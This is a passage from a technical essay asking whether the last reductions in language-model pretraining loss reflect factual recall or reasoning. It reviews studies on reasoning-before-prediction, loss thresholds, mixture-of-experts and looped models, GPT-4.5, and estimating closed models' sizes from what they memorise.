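Here p is the probability the model gives the right token after the thought, and p̄ is the probability given without a thought by a copy of the model that follows its training with a delay. If the thought raises the probability from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. If the thought lowers it to 5 per cent, the reward is −0.69 nats. The average reward over a text is the reduction in loss relative to the copy that doesn't think, which is close to what the converse test has to measure.

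The model writes 16 thoughts at each chosen position, and training favours those with above-average rewards. In an example from the paper, four thoughts receive rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four make the prediction worse, but training still raises the probability of the last one because it does the least harm. Two rounds later, its reward is slightly positive. A model can therefore start with useless thoughts and learn to write helpful ones without first being trained to reason.

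Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose one token at random from each document instead of looking for uncertain ones. They trained a base model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, on several kinds of text and tested it in mathematics and science. Its average score rose from 34.2 to 41.4 per cent after training on OmniMATH and to 42.1 after training on questions and answers from web pages. Ordinary training on a corpus of reasoning problems, with the same amount of computation, raised it to 38.0. So a model can learn to reason by predicting text that nobody selected for its mathematics. But questions and answers probably require more inference than most web pages, and the test scores don't measure how much the model's reasoning reduced its loss.

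The paper also gives losses, and they are the most direct evidence so far:

| Text | Loss before RLP (nats per token) | Loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, from Wikipedia | 1.77 | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| Nemotron-CrossThink, mainly reasoning problems | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Taken at face value, this result strongly supports the argument for reasoning. The fall on Wikipedia text is more than three times the reduction from fetched memories in a model of similar size. But the fall is also larger on Wikipedia text than on reasoning problems, which one would not expect if inference were responsible.

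The size of the drop is another reason for caution. The model had already been trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, and for its size and training, the Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.37 nats. A drop of 0.27 nats would remove nearly three quarters of that. By the same formula, getting the same drop from a larger network would take more than a thousand times the parameters. The formula was fitted to different text with a different tokenizer, so its estimates could be far off, but brief training on thoughts is unlikely to have lowered the loss this much through reasoning alone.

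Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not state clearly whether the model wrote thoughts while they measured these losses. If it did not, the fall came from changes to the network during training, not from reasoning before each prediction. The comparison also lacks a model given ordinary training on the same text, and it doesn't show which tokens the loss fell on.

One of the printed thoughts shows what reasoning about ordinary prose can look like. A news report describes a competition in which school classes design a Christmas ornament, and it breaks off after "The four winning classes will". In the thought, the model predicts that the sentence will add a detail, such as what the classes receive, and that the tone will stay neutral. The prediction probably helps, but it depends on knowing how news reports are written rather than on a chain of deduction that leads to the next word.

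### What a large or small gain would mean

If reasoning before predicting lowers the loss, the model already had the means to predict better but failed to use them in a single pass. Part of the improvement may come from recalling stored facts, much as someone who can't immediately name a theorem may remember it after writing down what it is about. Supporters of the argument for detail could accept a large improvement from better recall without changing their view.

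Extra computation alone seems to explain less. Zelikman and colleagues compare their results with earlier work that used a single "pause" token instead of a thought, which gave the network more time to compute but no words to write. The token raised scores on CommonsenseQA only from 26.9 to 28.8 per cent and lowered them on GSM8K. The two experiments trained their models differently, but the comparison suggests that the content of a thought matters.

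A small gain is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may be bad at reasoning about prose. The detective's last-page accusation follows from clues scattered over several hundred pages, and a dozen tokens of reasoning are too few to connect them. In an experiment with *RLP*, limiting thoughts to 64 tokens reduced the average test score from 34.0 to 11.5 per cent, while allowing up to 2,048 tokens raised it to 42.2. These scores measure performance on problems, not loss on text, but they show how much can depend on the length of the thoughts. The small average gain in Quiet-STaR is therefore a lower bound on how much reasoning could reduce the loss. Even in artificial tree languages, where notes provably help, a model must first learn which notes to write.

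The studies that found the clearest improvement in prediction used mathematical text, which creates the opposite bias. Solutions to competition problems contain many more reasoning steps than news, fiction or product pages do, so a gain on OmniMATH probably overstates the gain on a typical corpus.

### A measurement that would decide the matter

The missing quantity is the loss that reasoning saves per token over a representative corpus, divided according to what each token needs. Researchers could measure it as follows:

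1. Draw tokens at random from web pages, books, news and code in the proportions of a normal training corpus, including tokens that the model finds easy.
2. Give the model the relevant facts from an outside store, and measure its loss on each token with and without a thought. Both versions should have had the same amount of training on the same kinds of text.
3. Have readers label each token as common wording or copying, noise, stored fact or inference, without seeing the results.
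4. Average the saving within each label and multiply it by that label's share of the corpus.

Supplying the facts in both conditions prevents recall from counting as reasoning. In the earlier example of Marie Curie's fortieth birthday, the measured benefit of the thought would be only the 4 bits that addition saves once the birth year is known.

The model can write many different thoughts before the same token, so researchers have to average the token's probability across those thoughts before taking the logarithm. If the right token has a probability of 90 per cent after one thought and 10 per cent after another, the average is 50 per cent and the loss is 1 bit. Averaging the two losses instead gives 1.74 bits and makes reasoning look worse than it is.

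The experiment needs a manageable amount of compute. If the saving varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat, a sample of 40,000 tokens is enough to estimate the average to within about 0.01 nats. If the model writes 16 thoughts of 1,000 tokens for each sampled token, it writes 640 million tokens in total. As with learning times, labelling would probably be the harder part.

Here is an invented result:

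| What the token needs | Share of tokens | Saving per token (nats) | Contribution to the mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wording or copying | 65% | 0.004 | 0.0026 |
| Noise | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Stored fact | 8% | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Inference | 2% | 0.80 | 0.0160 |
| All tokens | 100% | | 0.0202 |

In this case, inference accounts for four fifths of the loss that reasoning removes but only 6 per cent of the 0.25 nats of reducible loss. Gwern would be right that the hard tokens need thought, but the result would not show that they make up most of the remaining loss. A defender of his view could reply that a better reasoner would have removed more.

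Researchers could test that reply by repeating the measurement with progressively better thoughts. They could save copies of a model as reinforcement learning trains it to solve harder problems, then use each copy to generate the thoughts while one fixed network makes all the predictions. The copies would contain roughly the same factual knowledge, so differences between them would mainly reflect how well they reason. If the reduction in loss on inference tokens kept growing, a large part of the remaining loss might well come from inference that today's models can't do. If the reduction levelled off at a few hundredths of a nat while the copies went on to solve much harder problems, inference would be a small part of the loss on ordinary text, however much it mattered for other purposes.

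## Which abilities improve as loss falls

Another way to judge what the last bits contribute is to compare models with different losses on tests of recall and reasoning, and see which scores rise as the loss falls. Researchers can also compare models with the same loss. If one of these recalls more facts and another reasons better, the loss alone doesn't determine what a model has learned.

### Improvement near the floor

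Some early evidence that the last bits of loss matter comes from image models. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models to predict images much as language models predict text. On images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with nearly a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the irreducible loss. When the researchers trained image models further to classify pictures, classification kept improving smoothly as the prediction loss approached the irreducible loss.

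The total loss flattens near the floor, but the reducible loss can keep halving. Suppose the reducible loss falls from 8 nats per image to 4 and then to 2, while classification errors fall from 40 per cent to 30 and then to 22.5. The reduction in error per nat rises from 2.5 percentage points in the first step to 3.75 in the second. Real results of this shape would support Gwern's claim about value. But they wouldn't show which abilities a language model gains, because recognising an object in a picture is neither recall of a stored fact nor inference in several steps.

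### Equal loss and equal scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues made the comparison for text in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models used the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text.

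Models with the same loss scored about the same on all 12 tasks, whether they were small and had trained for a long time or were large and had trained briefly. The tasks fell into two groups:

| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | Scores begin to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | From the start |
| Choosing a likely next event | HellaSwag | ClozeT | From the start |
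| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | From the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | From the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
| Arithmetic word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Below a loss of about 2.2 |

The threshold comes from the three long runs. On the exams and word problems, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then gradually improved. The 28 shorter runs still scored close to chance on these four tests when they ended.

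Recall therefore improved from the start and arithmetic only later, as Gwern expected. But the exams, which test knowledge of subjects such as history and law as well as reasoning, have the same threshold as the word problems. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests improved later because they are harder. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the delay, because RACE has a similar format and its scores rose from the start.

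Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly because tests give no credit for partial progress. To check this, Du and colleagues measured the probability that their models gave to the right option in each exam question. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent.

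They checked this only for the exams. An arithmetic word problem takes several steps and counts as solved only if the final answer is right, so a model could get steadily better at the steps before its score rises noticeably above zero. The threshold for arithmetic may therefore be partly an effect of the scoring.

Even if the threshold is real, it is well above the last bits of loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also began to improve at a loss of 2.2. By the Chinchilla formula, a model of that size still has a reducible loss of about 0.44 nats after 3 trillion tokens, nearly twice Chinchilla's own. The formula was fitted to different text, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that some reasoning appears while much of the reducible loss remains. That counts against nostalgebraist's suggestion that the important abilities might all depend on the last small amount of loss above the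 entropy.

In these runs, recall kept improving after arithmetic began to improve, so late reductions in loss came with gains in both factual recall and reasoning. TriviaQA scores rose almost linearly as loss fell, with a correlation of −0.994, so each reduction of a tenth of a nat came with roughly the same gain in recall.

Du and colleagues found much the same agreement between loss and scores in published charts for Meta's LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Early in its training, though, the largest model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. The charts covered only question answering and common sense, so they don't test the threshold.

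### More parameters or more text

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that the best model size for a given amount of computation differs between abilities. If loss alone determined every score, the best size would be the same for all of them.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A budget of 6 × 10^18 operations can therefore train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Roberts and colleagues trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. At each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss on the right answers to knowledge questions and the size with the lowest loss on code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard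 to define.

On average, models did best on knowledge questions with more parameters than the usual rule recommends, and best on code with fewer parameters and more training text. The researchers found this pattern in one group of tests and confirmed it in a second group they had set aside.

About 58 per cent of the training documents were rich in facts and 20 per cent contained code, so the difference might have come from the mixture. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual documents from 22 to 85 per cent and the share of code from 11 to more than 80. Increasing the share of text relevant to either skill increased the size of the best model for that skill. But when the shares were equal, knowledge still required more parameters than code. They ran this control only at the smallest budget.

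Facts seem to be harder to compress than code. This fits Gwern's argument that a network can replace a list of sums with a rule for addition. Tests that covered more programming languages also favoured larger models, perhaps because small ones can't store the details of rare languages. Code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning because predicting it often depends on remembering the names of functions and libraries.

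The result means that lowering loss can improve different abilities, depending on how a developer does it. Extra parameters favour recall, and extra text favours code. The conflict with Du and colleagues is smaller than it might seem, because loss changes little near the best model size for a given compute budget. Two models, one smaller than that size and one larger, could have slightly different strengths, and their test scores might still look the same on a chart.

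The results also depend on which held-out text is used to measure loss. When Roberts and colleagues raised the ratio of code to factual text, loss rose on two collections of web pages and fell on a collection of code. As loss on web pages rose, performance on knowledge questions fell and performance on code improved. This is weak evidence that web loss comes mainly from facts, because adding code also left less room in training for text that resembled web pages. The best model size also differed between the collections, by more than 30 per cent at the smallest budget (almost 50 per cent with some training mixtures) and by more than 10 per cent at the three largest.

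### Memory without more reasoning

Changing the architecture separates recall from reasoning more clearly. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small share, called the active parameters, on any one token. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters on every token.

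*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri et al., 2024) compared mixture-of-experts and dense models on artificial tasks that need only memory or only reasoning. The memory test used generated telephone books of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and measured the largest book that each model could reproduce with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The size of that book depended on the model's total number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters memorised more than a dense model with ten times as many.

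The reasoning task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 50 points. Extra experts didn't consistently help, and accuracy depended mainly on the active parameters. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that if a one-layer model is too narrow, no number of experts will let it determine whether a two-step route connects two given points. A somewhat wider dense model can.

They then trained both designs on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text, and trained a separate set on mathematics. Each mixture-of-experts model had between 8 and 64 experts in a layer, with one exception that had 256, and used two of them for each token. The comparison came out differently depending on what the researchers held equal:

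| Held equal | World knowledge | Common sense and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About the same | Dense models better |
| Perplexity on held-out text | Mixture-of-experts models better | About the same |

In the second row, the models predict text equally well, but those with experts recall more facts. So equal loss doesn't guarantee equal recall when architectures differ. Du and colleagues allowed for this by listing such architectures among the factors they did not study. If the models with experts recall more and reason equally well, then either they must predict something else worse, such as wording or style, or the facts in the quizzes must be too rare to affect the average loss much.

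Jelassi and colleagues also compared accuracy on mathematics problems from the training text with accuracy on new ones. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for models with experts, which suggests that they had memorised more of the problems. The training text for ordinary language also included questions from the tests' training sets, so the knowledge scores may partly reflect memory of those questions.

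### Reasoning without lower loss

A looped model has the opposite strengths. It runs its calculation through the same layers several times, which gives it more steps without more parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) began by testing this on addition. A network with a single layer almost never added 32 three-digit numbers correctly. With 12 passes through that layer, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as a network with 12 separate layers. The procedure for addition can therefore be stored in few parameters, as Gwern supposed, but running it takes many steps.

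They next trained language models on 250 billion tokens from the Pile. The standard model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The table gives test scores as percentages. The last column covers simple artificial puzzles, such as working out d from "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b".

| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions on a given text | Arithmetic word problems | Simple puzzles |
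|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, two passes | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, six passes | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers, trained to resemble a loop | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

With two passes, the 12-layer model has a loss 0.065 nats higher than the 24-layer model and recalls fewer facts, but it solves more word problems. The 4-layer model does better on the puzzles than the 24-layer model, although its loss is 0.17 nats higher.

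Saunshi and colleagues also plotted test scores against loss during training. At the same loss, looped and ordinary models scored about the same on recall, but looped models did better on word problems and questions about a given text. Mixtures of experts showed the reverse, with equal reasoning but different recall at equal loss, so models with the same loss can differ in either ability.

The last row of the table is the most informative, because that model has the same size, depth and training text as the standard one. Its training added a penalty that made successive blocks of four layers nearly identical. It solved 36.4 per cent of the word problems, compared with 29.3 per cent for the standard model, and its recall was slightly better, but its loss was only 0.003 nats lower. By the Chinchilla formula, a model of this size trained on this much text has a reducible loss of about 0.6 nats,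 so a clear improvement in simple reasoning came with a reduction of less than 1 per cent in that loss.

This is evidence against the claim that inference makes up most of the remaining loss, but it supports the claim that a few bits can matter a great deal. The model may also have become worse at something else, which would hide part of the drop in loss. Word problems for schoolchildren require only short chains of inference, and harder inference might account for more of the loss.

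The gains also varied with the details of training. Penalties on blocks of six and eight layers gave almost the same loss but raised the word-problem score only to 31.0 and 32.8. A weaker penalty on blocks of four layers lowered the puzzle score to 42.5. A variant that repeated only the network's middle layers solved 28.3 per cent of the word problems, slightly fewer than the standard model. The general pattern is probably real, but the size of any one gain is uncertain.

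### Differences between models at the same loss

Two models can also differ when both their loss and their architecture are the same. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, describe three cases in which models with equal loss differed on later tasks:

- Models that continued training after their loss had stopped falling did better than earlier checkpoints.
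- Models trained in the standard way did better than models trained adversarially to reach the same loss.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.

In the first two cases the architecture was the same. Many settings of a network's parameters can give the same loss, and Liu and colleagues argue that standard training has an implicit bias towards settings that transfer well to other tasks. If they are right, part of what a model gains late in training doesn't show in the loss.

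The advantage of larger models seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that size makes no difference at a given loss. They reply that the earlier results concern models trained further on each task and models whose loss is already close to its minimum, and that large language models are usually far from that point. This may be right for most models so far, but the argument about the last bits concerns models that do approach the minimum, where loss may be a poorer guide to ability.

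### The case of GPT-4.5

Deployed systems are much larger than the models in these experiments. The clearest example of a developer relying on pretraining, the initial training to predict text, is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest chat model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), more pretraining gives models broader knowledge and better intuition, while training them to write out a chain of thought lets them solve complex problems in science and logic. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* adds "associative thinking" to the benefits of pretraining.

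The table compares GPT-4.5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o, and with o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
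| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row, in both recall and reasoning, and its score on competition mathematics was four times as high. But o3-mini solved more than twice as many of those problems as GPT-4.5, while answering only 15 per cent of the factual questions. For competition mathematics, training in reasoning helped far more than additional pretraining and didn't require a large store of facts. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model* notes that GPT-4.5 also fell short of reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic.

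Despite its reasoning training, o3-mini did worse than both of the other models on the freelance programming jobs. Reasoning models aren't always poor at recall, since OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 answered 47 per cent of the factual questions, more than GPT-4o.

These scores can't show how much each ability gained from a given fall in loss, because OpenAI published no losses for the models. Even published losses would be hard to compare across tokenizers and training texts. Besides changing pretraining between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, OpenAI changed the architecture and optimisation methods and added new training after pretraining, some of it with data derived from smaller models.

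### Estimating the size of closed models from what they know

Developers don't usually publish the sizes of their closed models either. In 2026, several researchers tried to infer these sizes from what the models had memorized. Their results also show which abilities still depend on size.

For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. The facts range from famous to very obscure. Li tested 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores. The fitted line gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score.

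The estimates are rough, with a 90 per cent range of about a factor of three in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the central estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusing questions can also make a model look smaller than it is. On Li's scale, a model that refuses 8 per cent of the questions despite knowing the answers appears less than a third of its real size. Li attributes the low estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 236 billion parameters, to such refusals.

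Li's comparison across time gives more direct evidence about the last bits. Other researchers had found that on common tests, including tests of reasoning, new models match models twice their size released about three and a half months earlier. If recall improved as quickly, models of a given size should gain about 1.3 percentage points a month on Li's questions. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Improved methods have made models of a given size better at reasoning but have hardly increased the number of facts they hold.

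Thinking before answering also added little. In 30 pairs of models with and without a thinking mode, thinking raised the average score by 2.3 points. The gain came mostly on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones. Thinking seems to help a model retrieve stored facts, as in the Quiet-STaR examples, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. In mixture-of-experts models, recall depended more on total parameters than on active ones, which agrees with Jelassi and colleagues.

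Part of the relation between size and recall comes from how Li chose the questions. He ranked them by which of six progressively larger models could answer them, and dropped the 15 per cent or so that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This filter makes scores rise more consistently with size than they would on a random set of facts. It doesn't obviously explain why recall didn't improve with release date. Li also excluded any question that could be answered by reasoning, so his results can't show how much of ordinary text depends on facts that must be recalled.

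*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve based on the number of parameters and how often the topic appears in the training text. Models invent plausible references for the rarest topics. Accuracy rises steadily over a middle range and levels off for the most common topics. Larger models extend their recall to rarer topics instead of improving equally on all of them, which is the order the quantization model predicts. The curve explains about 60 per cent of the variation across 16 models, leaving much of it to other factors.

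Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used a different method, estimating each model's minimum size from how accurately it reproduces fragments of popular texts it has memorised. The estimates rise sharply from one generation to the next for some developers, while others seem to keep their models below a fixed size. If models in the second group have become better at reasoning, larger size is unlikely to be the main cause. But the estimates are lower bounds, and a developer could also have changed how much popular text its models memorise.

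Together, these studies support part of the argument that the last bits of loss mostly encode detail. Adding parameters reliably helps models learn rarer facts, and developers have found other ways to improve reasoning. But none of the studies measures loss, so they don't show that rarer facts account for most of the drop in loss as models grow.

### Pretraining as a foundation for reasoning

Supporters of the claim can reply that the comparison with o3-mini is unfair to pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and pretraining may supply abilities that a model rarely shows before reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it similarly predicted that smarter and more knowledgeable models would be "an even stronger foundation for reasoning".

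As in Lambert's calculation, a small fall in loss could make a large difference to reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gets 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of producing a successful attempt to learn from. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in 20, the chance is 56 per cent. Making a solution fifty times as probable reduces its total loss by 5.6 bits, which is less than 0.006 bits per token for a solution of 1,000 tokens.

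GPT-4.5's results give this reply some support, since the model solved four times as many competition problems as GPT-4o without being trained to reason at length. The threshold that Du and colleagues found is also consistent with it, because a model that still solves almost no word problems would give reinforcement learning very little to reward. But OpenAI's statement was a prediction about its own product, and GPT-4.5's scores also reflect its training after pretraining.

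The scores of o3-mini suggest that mathematical reasoning doesn't require knowing many obscure facts. They don't show that it requires little pretraining, because a small model can learn from worked solutions written by a larger one and so benefit indirectly from the larger model's pretraining. OpenAI doesn't say whether o3-mini learned this way.

Researchers could test the reply by saving checkpoints of one model at several losses, giving each the same reinforcement learning, and comparing how well they reason afterwards. They should also include pairs of models like those of Saunshi and colleagues, which have the same loss but reason differently before reinforcement learning. If the final scores followed the loss, a lower loss would be valuable even when it didn't improve reasoning before reinforcement learning. If they followed the earlier reasoning scores instead, developers could make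 a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning without lowering its loss.
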